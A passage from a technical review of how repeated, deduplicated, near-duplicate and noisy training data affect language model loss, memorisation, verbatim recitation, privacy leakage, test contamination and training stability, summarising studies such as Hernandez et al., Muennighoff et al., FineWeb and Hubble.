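At about 60 billion parameters, the law puts the peak at one repeat, which means the model sees each document in the pool once and nothing is repeated. The law therefore cannot hold at that size. A model of 7 billion parameters might be most vulnerable at around eight repeats, but no run in the study used a model near that size.

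The extrapolation also depends on how one counts parameters. Outside the tables that store the vocabulary, the 34M model has only 4.9 million parameters and the 344M model has 169 million. A line through the same two peaks, drawn against this smaller count, would put the peak at about 15 repeats for a model with 7 billion such parameters, and would fall to one repeat only past 500 billion.

The most damaging amount of repeated data grows slightly more slowly than compute, with a fitted exponent of 0.93, although the paper's abstract describes it as growing faster. It grows faster than the training text, which increases only as the square root of compute when the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. The pool of repeated data predicted by the law therefore eventually exceeds the 10% of tokens set aside for it.

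### Why the damage peaks in the middle

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) found a similar peak in models trained on 100 billion tokens each. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that repeats made up 10% of the training tokens, reduced the performance of an 800-million-parameter model to about that of a model half its size trained without repeats.

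They explained the damage with some rough arithmetic. An 800M model typically has a loss of about 2.0 and a 400M model about 2.2, while text that a model has completely memorised has a loss of 0. Suppose that the 800M model memorises the repeated tenth of its data, and that this uses so much of its capacity that it handles everything else like a 400M model. Its average training loss is then

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

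This is slightly below 2.0, so the exchange lowers the training loss even though the model gets worse on new text. The damage is greatest for pools of intermediate size, which the model can memorise only by using a large part of its capacity. A large pool repeated only a few times is too big to memorise, and a tiny pool takes up little capacity. In the experiments, the damage peaked as training loss on the repeated text approached zero. Developers who know which documents are duplicates could therefore watch for a sharp fall in the loss on them.

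Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a much simpler system, a linear regression. Each example has many random features, and its label is a weighted sum of all of them, but the learner sees only *m* of the features. The training set contains *n* examples that occur once and *d* examples that occur *r* times each. For a given set of visible features, the expected error on new examples is

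‖β(hidden)‖² × [1 + tr((*C*ᵤ + *rC*_d)⁻¹ (*C*ᵤ + *r*²*C*_d) (*C*ᵤ + *rC*_d)⁻¹)]

The vector β(hidden) contains the true weights of the features hidden from the learner. The matrices *C*ᵤ and *C*_d summarise the visible features of the unique and the repeated examples, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The *r*² in the middle causes the damage. Hidden features act as noise, which partly cancels out across *r* different examples but adds up across *r* copies of one example, because it is identical in each copy. The learner then fits this noise as if it were a pattern in the visible features.

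Suppose that repeats make up 10% of a training set of *T* examples. While the pool size *d* is much larger than *m*, the trace is approximately (0.9 + 0.1*r*) × *m*/*T*, so two copies of each repeated example increase it by 10% and eleven copies double it. But more copies of each example also mean a smaller pool. Once *d* is far below *m*, the learner can fit the repeated examples almost exactly and still have most of its *m* weights free for the rest. The extra error is then at most about *d*/*m*, which shrinks with the pool. The error therefore rises and then falls as the number of copies grows.

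In simulations of linear regression, the pool size at which learners performed worst was larger for those with more visible features, much as it was for larger language models. Linear regression has no layers and does not process text, so the peak in error does not require anything specific to language models. But the simulations cannot show that language models fail for the same reason.

### Damage to copying

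Average loss can understate the harm that repeated data does to particular abilities. Hernandez and colleagues trained models on data with 3% repeated tokens, at the most damaging number of repeats. They tested copying by giving the models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel 11 times in a row, which a good model should predict better with each copy. Some models did only as well on this test as models a third of their size trained without repeated data, even though their performance on ordinary text matched that of models at most 15% smaller.

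Induction heads are the parts of a model that copy by finding the last place where the current token occurred and predicting whatever followed it there. Hernandez and colleagues found that repeated data damaged these heads more than it worsened overall loss. The effect was visible in a very small, single-layer model on a paragraph where the name "Potters" occurs several times. At the name's last three occurrences, the model trained without repeats gave "ters" a probability of over 97% after "Pot", but the model trained with 10% repeats gave it less than 4%.

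Further training on fresh text repaired much of the damage. An 800M model that had spent half its training on repeats at the worst setting performed like a model a tenth of its size trained without repeats. After more training on Python code, it performed like a model 1.6 times smaller than one trained on the code from scratch. By then it had forgotten the repeated text but still did worse than a model trained without repeats.

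### Repeating the whole corpus

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that repeating an entire corpus up to about four times barely harms performance, a more reassuring result that developers often cite. They trained one model of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion different tokens, and another on 44 billion tokens repeated four times. The second model's final validation loss was only 0.5% higher. In separate tests with 4.2-billion-parameter models, benchmark scores did not differ significantly for up to about four passes.

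They summarised around 400 runs with a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. If a corpus has *U* unique tokens and the model reads it *R* more times after the first pass, then

effective data = *U* + 15*U* × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))

After four passes, *R* is 3 and the effective data come to 3.7*U*, which is 93% of the value of four corpora of new text. After 16 passes they come to 10.5*U*, or 66% of the value of 16 corpora. The total cannot exceed 16*U*, no matter how many passes follow.

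These results are compatible with the damage that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured, because the two experiments repeat text in very different ways. Four passes over the whole corpus give every document the same weight, and the model has about 0.2 parameters for each unique token, so it can memorise at most a small part of the corpus. In the worst 344M run, each document in the pool had 155 times the weight of an ordinary document. The model had about 76 parameters for each token in the pool, so it could memorise the pool, and doing so reduced the training loss.

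Whether repetition is "nearly free" also depends on whether the effect is measured in loss or in compute. On the curve for the 344M model, a 0.5% rise in loss corresponds to about 8% of compute. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their models on different text with a different vocabulary, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that four passes are equivalent to losing a noticeable amount of compute.

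Whole-corpus repetition does become harmful in the end. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise partway through training in some runs, such as those with 44 passes, but their formula cannot represent this, because it makes extra passes worthless at worst. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, corrected the omission with hundreds of models of 15 million to one billion parameters. They kept the usual benefit of more training tokens but added a penalty. In its simplest form it is

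penalty = *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*

where *P* is a constant fitted to the data. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token. In a more detailed version of the law, each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

This changes the advice for a developer with little text. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues recommends a model of 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new one recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 19.3. (Perplexity is another form of validation loss, e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

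They also found that strong weight decay, which continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero, reduced the penalty by about 70%. They used a value of 1.0, while the usual value is 0.1. Chudnovsky and colleagues used 0.01, so their models may have been unusually prone to memorising the repeated pool. No one has yet repeated their experiment with stronger weight decay.

### Deduplication within and across crawls

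If a concentrated pool of repeats is so harmful, removing every duplicate from a corpus seems the obvious remedy. Pipelines usually look for duplicates with MinHash, which compares the five-word runs in pages. To compute each number for a page, MinHash gives every run a pseudo-random value and keeps the smallest. Two pages therefore share a number only if the run with the smallest value across both pages occurs in each of them.

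Suppose another website copies the 200-word article about Amara Osei and changes one word. The article has 196 five-word runs, and the change alters five of them. The two versions share 191 of 201 distinct runs, or 95%, and FineWeb's settings are practically certain to match them. If the other website changes ten words spread through the article, the share falls to 59% and the chance of a match to about 20%.

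*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a web corpus whose developers computed 9,000 numbers per page to detect duplicates. When they tried settings that needed less computation, such as the 10 numbers per page used for an older corpus called the Pile, they found fewer duplicates and got worse models.

Penedo and colleagues expected more deduplication to always help, but found that deduplicating FineWeb's 96 snapshots together produced worse models than deduplicating each one separately. They first worked backwards from the newest snapshot, removing any page that matched one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. Models of 1.71 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion of those tokens, scored barely higher than models trained without deduplication and far below models trained on RefinedWeb. Deduplicating each snapshot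 separately left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of these matched those trained on RefinedWeb.

To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took one snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that the process had kept and another on the text it had removed, which they first deduplicated by itself, leaving 171 billion tokens. The model trained on the removed text did better. When they read samples, they found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages in the text that had been kept.

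This is probably because good pages tend to stay online and appear in snapshot after snapshot, while a page of random keywords may appear only once. Deleting every page that has a later copy therefore removes much of an old snapshot's best text. Penedo and colleagues suggest that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They present this as a hypothesis, although several milder forms of deduplication across snapshots also failed to beat deduplicating each snapshot separately.

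Other results are consistent with this. Muennighoff and colleagues removed all documents that shared a passage of 100 characters with another document, then repeated the remaining 21 billion tokens four times. This did not improve the benchmark scores of a 4.2-billion-parameter model, though they note that deduplication may still reduce memorisation. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated FineWeb2 and then repeated selected pages. The repetition improved results even in languages where deduplication had helped little or not at all.

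### Semantic duplicates

MinHash cannot detect a translation or a thorough rewrite. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report that whether these semantic duplicates act like copies depends on the model as well as the text. They made altered versions of 1,000 documents from the deduplicated FineWeb-Edu by replacing 5% of the letters, deleting 5% of the words, capitalising every other letter, or translating the document into Chinese, French or German.

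For each version they computed the gradient, the list of adjustments that training on it would make to a model's parameters. They then compared the gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. If two documents have nearly the same gradient, a model learns nearly the same thing from each.

In weaker models, a document and its translation often had gradients no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. These models responded mainly to the language and the letters. In more capable models, the gradients of a document and its altered versions were consistently more alike. The similarity also increased during training, and larger models reached a given level in fewer steps. A large model may therefore learn largely the same thing from an English article and its German translation, while a small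 model may learn something different from each.

Kazdan and colleagues also studied how common close matches are. They ran all 192 million documents in the corpus through an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. Nearest neighbours get closer as a sample grows. They did so at a steady rate up to about a million documents, but beyond about 10 million they got closer much faster than that trend predicted. In a corpus of 44 million documents written by a language model, they departed from the trend at about a tenth of the sample size. The embedding model is imperfect, and a close neighbour may not have the same meaning.

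To combine the two effects, Kazdan and colleagues derived an effective sample size, the number of completely independent documents that would give the same quality of training signal:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)/*K*)

Here *n* is the number of documents the model is trained on, and *K* is the number of different meanings among them. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, is the similarity between the gradients of two documents that mean the same thing.

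Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents but only 50 million different meanings. For a weak model with a ρ of 0.1, the denominator is 1.2, and the corpus is worth 83 million independent documents. For a stronger model with a ρ of 0.5, the denominator is 2, and the same corpus is worth 50 million. Exact copies have a ρ of 1, which would reduce the corpus's worth to 33 million. Adding documents without adding new meanings cannot raise the effective number above *K*/ρ.

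The formula relies on every meaning being about equally common, so it does not suit a corpus in which a few documents have thousands of copies. If one document made up 10% of a corpus, the formula would treat the whole corpus as equivalent to about 100 independent documents at most. The experiments with tiny pools did not find a reduction anywhere near that large.

### Why small test runs can miss the harm

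Developers usually train a series of small models first and extend the trend in their losses to predict the loss of a large one. Kazdan and colleagues tested whether this works when the supply of different documents is limited. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. With small pools, the smallest models still followed the normal trend, but the larger a model was, the further its loss was above the trend. A prediction based on the small models would therefore have been too optimistic.

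A small training run repeats little of its data. Suppose the pool contains one billion tokens and each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. A 34M-parameter model reads 680 million tokens, so it sees each document less than once on average. A 344M-parameter model sees each document about seven times, and a 7B-parameter model about 140 times.

The same number of repeats does more harm in a larger model. According to the law fitted by Chudnovsky and colleagues, 150 repeats are close to the worst case for a 344M model but far below the peak for a 34M model. A small model also treats translations and rewrites as new text, so semantic duplicates do it little harm. In the example of 50 million meanings, a test run on one million documents with a ρ of 0.1 would lose only 0.2% of its effective sample.

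Kazdan and colleagues could predict the extra loss accurately once they included the number of different documents. They fitted it with

extra loss, as a share of the clean loss = *a* × *C*^β × *K*^(−γ)

where *a*, β and γ are constants. The predictions were off by 0.77% on average. When they estimated *K* from the similarity of neighbouring documents instead of using the true number, the average error was 0.90%. However, they could not afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates reliably, and used exact copies as a substitute. They describe this as a worst case, since a translation never has exactly the same gradient as the original. The harm that semantic duplicates do to a large model is therefore a prediction that nobody in these studies has measured directly.

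FineWeb's deduplication ablation was also a small run in this sense. Its models trained on 350 billion of 20 trillion tokens, or 1.75%. A page with one copy in each of the 96 snapshots would have appeared fewer than two times on average, but it would appear 96 times in a run on all 20 trillion tokens. The ablation shows that text with copies in other snapshots is worth keeping, but it cannot show how training on all of those copies affects a large model.

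## Repeated passages and verbatim recitation

Even when duplicates barely change a model's average loss, they can cause it to recite a passage word for word. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found 61,036 copies of a 61-word sentence about wedding design in the training text of C4, Google's corpus of web text, and another 61 in its validation text. C4's developers had already removed repeated paragraphs, so the sentence presumably survived because the surrounding text differed from page to page.

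### Finding repeats with a suffix array

MinHash compares whole pages and can miss one shared sentence. Lee and colleagues therefore joined all the documents into one long sequence and built a suffix array, which lists every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted texts are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so the array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting puts texts that begin alike next to each other. The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word. A program can then find every repeat by comparing neighbours instead of checking all pairs.

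Removing repeated passages of at least 50 tokens cut C4 by 7%. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original corpus and on deduplicated versions, then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. After one pass over the original corpus, 1.9% of the tokens the model generated were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The share fell to 0.14% with suffix-array deduplication and 0.19% with MinHash.

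Recitation was much more common with prompts. When Lee and colleagues gave the model trained on the original corpus the first 32 tokens of a duplicated document, it produced a nearly identical continuation over 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated text also continued duplicated documents correctly more often than unique ones, so some effect of the duplicates remained.

### Copies, model size and prompt length

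In a test that is now common, Carlini and colleagues (2022) prompted a model with the start of a training passage, generated the most probable token at each step, and checked whether the result matched the original exactly. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) summarises this and related work as identifying three main influences on recall: the number of copies, model size and prompt length.

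A later experiment shows all three. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) further trained two GPT-Neo models on public-domain books in which they had planted artificial 100-token passages. They then prompted the models with the first 50 or 75 tokens of a passage and measured how accurately the models produced the rest. To calculate the score, they divided the number of token edits needed to correct the remaining text by its length and subtracted the result from 1.

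| Model | 50-token prompt: 1 copy | 50-token prompt: 10 copies | 75-token prompt: 1 copy | 75-token prompt: 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 12% | 21% | 15% | 32% |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 11% | 34% | 19% | 47% |

For the larger model with the longer prompt, increasing the copies of a passage from one to ten reduced the average number of edits needed in the last 25 tokens from about 20 to about 13. Individual passages varied widely around these averages.

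### Passages inserted a known number of times

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a larger controlled injection, training models of one and eight billion parameters from scratch. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, and randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also deleted any matching text already in the corpus so the counts were accurate. The insertions made up only 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus and did not reduce the models' general ability.

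The 8B model needed fewer copies than the 1B model to recall a text. With the same insertions, an 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens recalled less than one trained on 100 billion. A count such as "16 copies" is therefore hard to interpret without the corpus size.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single copy. They reran the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, which follows 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. They used 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, mostly research papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. They compared the resulting model with one already released by the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo's developer, which was trained on the same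 data in the same order without the insertions.

For each document *d*, they calculated

gain(*d*) = *L*(altered model, *d*) − *L*(comparison model, *d*)

where *L* is the average log-probability per token. The effect of training on a document is its gain minus that of its held-out partner. The subtraction is essential, because even research papers that stayed out of the training data gained 0.042, probably because the altered model had seen many similar papers. That is more than the 0.023 effect of inserting a paper once.

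Across all previously unseen documents, inserting one copy made each token about 2% more probable, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents, Banaei and colleagues could identify only 4% of the inserted ones. For research papers alone, they could identify 6% with one copy, 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher copy counts.

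The measured gains allow a rough estimate of how copies of a document affect recitation, although detecting that a model trained on a document is different from getting the model to recite it. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a log-probability gain of *g* per token multiplies the chance of a 25-token passage by e^(25*g*). This assumes that the passage gains as much per token as the average paper.

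| Copies | Effect per token | Chance of a given 25-token passage, relative to no copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 0.040 | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 0.080 | 7.4 times |
| 8 | 0.159 | 54 times |
| 16 | 0.328 | 3,700 times |
| 32 | 0.726 | 76 million times |

The effect per token grows in proportion to the number of copies, so the chance of reciting the whole passage grows exponentially. Suppose the model would correctly continue a predictable passage it had never seen once in 100,000 attempts. Sixteen copies would raise that chance to about 4%. A more surprising passage, with a loss of 2 per token, starts at about 2 in 10²², and this 1B model would still almost never recite it after 32 copies. This would explain why models recite boilerplate after fewer copies than distinctive prose.

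The two studies differ on whether the timing of the copies matters. Wei and colleagues found that a 1B model had forgotten texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, while it recalled texts inserted in the last quarter better than texts spread throughout. They recommend placing sensitive text early. In the OLMo 2 run, the effect of early documents also faded, to 21% of its peak, compared with 82% for the latest documents. But the peak was much higher for early documents, because the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) fell steadily to zero during the stage, so early documents ended up about as detectable as late ones. Early placement may therefore help only under some learning-rate schedules.

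### What near-duplicates add

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much an altered copy contributes compared with an exact one. They planted each artificial passage once in its original form, along with nine altered versions. They then found the number of exact copies, *ν*, that made the original equally easy to detect. The value of one altered version, as a share of an exact copy, is

*ρ* = (*ν* − 1) / (10 − 1)

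With 10% of the tokens replaced, *ρ* was between 0.60 and 0.65 in four models of about one to three billion parameters. At 0.65, the original and its nine altered versions had the effect of about seven exact copies. Even versions with half their tokens replaced had a *ρ* of 0.13 to 0.19.

These near-duplicates can easily escape deduplication. FineWeb's MinHash settings would probably miss the copy of the Osei article with ten changed words, even though that is a change of only 5%. Shilov and colleagues measured a *ρ* of 0.80 in GPT-Neo 1.3B for a change of that size.

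Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Paraphrases by three language models had a *ρ* of only 0.13 to 0.34, and those that kept more of the original wording scored higher. Replacing 15% of the tokens with random ones, which badly distorts the meaning, gave 0.43. Semantic duplicates may still affect general ability like copies do, as Kazdan and colleagues predict for large models, but they seem to contribute little to recitation. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might respond more to meaning.

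To see how common near-duplicates are, the researchers searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 passages that each still had about 1,000 exact copies, and found that each had, on average, about 4,000 more near-duplicates within 14 token edits. Many repeated passages come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details. The researchers extrapolated the counts from 5% of the corpus, and the counts apply to heavily repeated passages, not typical ones.

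### Recitation after the copies are gone

Deleting every copy of a database record removes the record, but a language model can still complete a passage verbatim after every exact copy is deleted from its pretraining data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens. The 1.6B model completed 151,598 such passages. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them.

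A search of the training data for text resembling a random selection of the surviving passages found near-duplicates of every one. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that had five consecutive tokens in common with a passage, reduced the share to about 1%. Most of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that text.

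Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can assemble a text from damaged copies. They took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, including a social media post, and made up to 2,000 versions of each with different tokens replaced at random. Even when half the tokens were replaced, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original post word for word. The missing tokens differed between versions, so together the versions contained the whole text. The test was artificial and used far more versions than most texts have, but it shows why a search for long exact matches cannot prove that a corpus lacks a passage.

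### Privacy, copyright and test scores

Personal details can leak after fairly few copies. The 8B Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied missing details from biographies with close to 100% accuracy after 16 copies, if the person asking already knew most of the other facts. Accuracy was much lower if they knew only the name. Removing such details after training is difficult. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on an 8B model, and all of them also damaged its recall of similar biographies it was supposed to keep. Deduplication is not a solution for passwords or medical records, because it leaves one copy in the data.

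The amount a model has memorised could affect the outcome of a copyright dispute, but that amount depends on how it is measured. In the same 8B model, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on it, while a test of exact recitation showed no difference until there were 16 copies. Authors who want to prove that a developer used their work are more likely to succeed with a collection than with one document. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection. That estimate assumes an ideal comparison model, and using the publicly released checkpoint from before mid-training would require 87 pairs.

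Test-set contamination is duplication between the training data and the questions used to evaluate a model. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of C4's validation documents had near-duplicates in the training text. Transformer-XL, an older model trained on a news corpus, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.6 on the others. In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on three benchmarks. Performance on unseen questions from the same benchmarks mostly stayed the same, but it fell on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The models also did worse on WinoGrande questions they had seen in another format than on new ones. Contamination can therefore raise a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure, although Bordt and Pawelczyk found that gains on ARC-Easy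 carried over to ARC-Challenge.

### Repetition that developers want

Models also learn to quote famous speeches and proverbs accurately by seeing them many times. They need memorised information to answer factual questions without looking anything up. Lee and colleagues counted all copied text as a problem, but acknowledge that some of it, such as a public figure's words, may be worth memorising. They add that deduplication can remove attributions, because credit lines recur across documents, and leave a model with the content but not its source. As Liu and colleagues tightened their filter, famous quotations became rarer among the passages that the models could still complete.

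Models can learn facts without seeing identical copies of a passage. Wei and colleagues trained another 8B model on reworded versions of the biographies. At high copy counts, it was better at supplying details from a name alone than the model trained on identical copies. Developers could therefore remove repeated wording and keep varied accounts of the same facts, although this would not help with quotations, where the exact wording matters. Training on reworded text does not always work for facts either, since models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions failed to answer the originals. Models also learn private facts from varied wording as readily as public ones, so deduplication gives little protection to a person whose details appear in many differently worded articles.

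## Random and repetitive text

Some text on the web has no meaning. A website may return gibberish to an automated crawler, and a software changelog may be full of identifiers such as "4f2a9c1e0d". Researchers call such text noise. An encoding fault such as "RenÃ©" is not noise in this sense, because it garbles the same letter in the same way every time, and a model can learn the pattern. Other pages have almost no content because they repeat one symbol or phrase thousands of times.

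A random string in a database field spoils one value, but in training every token affects parameters that the model also uses for other text, so noise could in principle damage everything the model learns.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found that even a corpus with 20% noise did little harm. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, found that noise can ruin a training run. These results seem to contradict each other, but the experiments' designs differed in almost every respect.

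| | Ru and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 124 million parameters, with one check at 774 million | 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters |
| Share of noise | 1%, 5% and 20% | 5% to 70% |
| Source of noise tokens | Whole vocabulary, or a narrow band of it | Five tokens in most experiments |
| Position of noise | Separate text after the ordinary corpus | Between the tokens of ordinary documents |
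| Runs per setting | 1 | 20 |
| Result | Loss rises by about 1% at most | Some runs diverge |

### Random tokens after the ordinary text

Ru and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on OpenWebText, a corpus of 8 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To imitate gibberish, they sampled tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,256. They made about 100 of these tokens more frequent, because some tokens are also more common in real gibberish. Each model processed about 197 billion tokens, equivalent to about 25 passes through the corpus.

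On clean validation text, 5% noise raised the loss by 0.2% and 20% noise raised it by about 1%. No run diverged. Part of the increase occurred because the models trained on less ordinary text in the same number of steps, and the gap narrowed when Ru and colleagues corrected for this. In the 774M model, 5% noise raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.83 after 100,000 steps.

These effects are small compared with those of repeated documents. On the curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted, a 1% rise in the loss of a 344M model is equivalent to losing about 15% of its compute. That is slightly less than the 20% of compute used to train the model on noise, so the random tokens seem to have been useless but not harmful. Repeated documents that made up 10% of the tokens had an effect equivalent to losing up to 33% of compute. The two studies used different data and training lengths, so the comparison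 is rough.

Ru and colleagues also tested whether noise had made the models' internal representations of text less useful. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its output for four tasks, such as rating film reviews and sorting newsgroup posts by topic. With a linear classifier, average accuracy was 71.16% for the clean model and 71.28%, 71.13% and 71.26% for those trained with 1%, 5% and 20% noise. The models trained with noise had slightly lower losses on research papers and Wikipedia articles than the clean model, but this may be due to chance because there was only one model per setting.

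### Why separate noise hardly competes with ordinary text

Ru and colleagues assume that no prefix (the tokens that come before a prediction) occurs in both the noise and the ordinary text. If α is the share of noise, the training loss then splits into two parts:

training loss = (1 − α) × loss on ordinary text + α × loss on noise

The model can make different predictions after ordinary prefixes and random ones. These predictions conflict only because they depend on the same parameters. Suppose a model could predict noise better by becoming slightly worse at ordinary text. With 5% noise, this would reduce the training loss only if the loss on noise fell by more than 19 times as much as the loss on ordinary text rose. With 20% noise, it would have to fall by more than four times as much.

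A model can gain very little from training on uniform noise. The best it can do is give all 50,256 tokens the same probability, for a loss of ln 50,256, or about 10.8. In the experiment, the loss on the noise fell very slowly during training.

Ru and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. Let *p*(clean) and *p*(noise) be e^(−loss) on each kind of text for a model trained without noise. Let *k* be the amount of *p*(clean) that the model must give up to raise *p*(noise) by one unit. Noise does not change the best solution at all if

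α ≤ *k* × *p*(noise) / (*p*(clean) + *k* × *p*(noise))

Above this share, the best solution does change, but only slightly if *k* is large. Ru and colleagues estimated from their own runs that *k* is well above 1. They apply the same argument to multilingual models. English and French text share few prefixes, so they argue that adding one language need not harm the other much.

The theorem describes the best solution a model could reach, and Ru and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the path training takes. It also depends on noise being separate from ordinary text. If a random token appears in the middle of a sentence, the prefix before it is ordinary, so any probability the model assigns to the random token reduces the probability left for ordinary continuations.

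### Noise with a lower loss and lower accuracy

The theorem implies that noise should raise loss less if it is easier to predict. Ru and colleagues tested this by drawing 5% noise from a Gaussian distribution of token numbers with a mean of 25,128 and a standard deviation of 500. About 95% of this noise came from only 2,000 tokens, and a model that learned the distribution could reach a loss of about 7.6 on it. As predicted, the model trained with Gaussian noise had a lower loss on ordinary text than one trained with 5% uniform noise.

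However, its average accuracy with a linear classifier was 69.78%, compared with 71.13% for uniform noise. Accuracy fell most on a film-review task with five possible ratings, from 49.04% to 46.15%. When Ru and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, the difference disappeared (71.08% against 70.93%). The model still represented the relevant information, but apparently in a form that was harder for a linear classifier to use.

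This result is the main evidence for their warning that noise can harm performance on later tasks without a corresponding rise in loss. It comes from a single pretrained model. They also propose a training method that makes classifiers less sensitive to small disturbances, which raised the Gaussian model's average to 70.67%. The method raised the clean model's average by almost as much, so its benefit is not specific to noise.

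### More junk than text

Random text can make up most of a corpus without ruining a model, if the model is large enough and trains for long enough. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, started with 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl and added two kinds of junk. One was random sequences of 10,000 invented words, such as "hqovl" and "wesqae". The other was additional web pages with their words in random order, up to eight times the size of the original text.

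Adding either shuffled pages or invented words raised the loss on clean text in a model of 15 million parameters. The gap shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with shuffled pages reached a lower loss than the model trained without them after about 11 billion training tokens, except where there was eight times as much shuffled text as original text. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", so they added new information as well as junk. The invented words contained no such information, yet large models trained with them came close to the loss of models trained without them, and a 20% addition helped slightly.

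Mohri and colleagues also tested the MassiveText rules that filter out text with repeated lines and phrases, which removed more than half of the tokens in the Common Crawl sample. With enough training, models of at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on the filtered one. This does not show that the repetition itself helped, because the rules presumably also discard useful text.

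All these models trained on a small corpus many times over. A developer with plenty of text and limited compute is in the opposite position, and the junk did raise the loss in the runs with little compute.

### When noise makes training diverge

Zhang and colleagues tested how random tokens affect training stability. They inserted the tokens into ordinary text from the training mixture of Meta's Llama 4 and trained each model for 20,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value so far for at least 600 steps in a row, so brief spikes did not count. A rise of 0.5 means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by about 40%.

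Whether a run diverges depends partly on its random seed. Of four 1.3B runs with 15% noise that differed only in seed, two diverged. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 20 models per setting and reported the percentage that diverged. None of the 20 runs on clean text diverged at any model size.

Training runs of a 540M model with 55% noise diverged more often when the noise was drawn from a smaller set of tokens. The sets contained 5, 50, 500, 5,000, 50,000 or all 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The choice of tokens hardly mattered. Five tokens that each occurred about 12 million times in the clean text had much the same effect as five that never occurred there. Small sets are more realistic, because strings such as file identifiers use only digits and a few letters.

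The experiment does not establish why noise drawn from five tokens is worse than noise drawn from 200,000. One likely reason is that the noise is concentrated in so few tokens. At 55% noise, each of the five makes up 11% of the training data, while noise from the full vocabulary adds less than 0.0003% per token. Noise from five tokens is also much easier to predict, with a best possible loss of 1.6 instead of 12.2, so the model can lower its training loss a lot by learning to recognise it. According to Ru and colleagues' theorem, predictable noise should barely change the best solution, but it evidently makes training towards that solution less stable.

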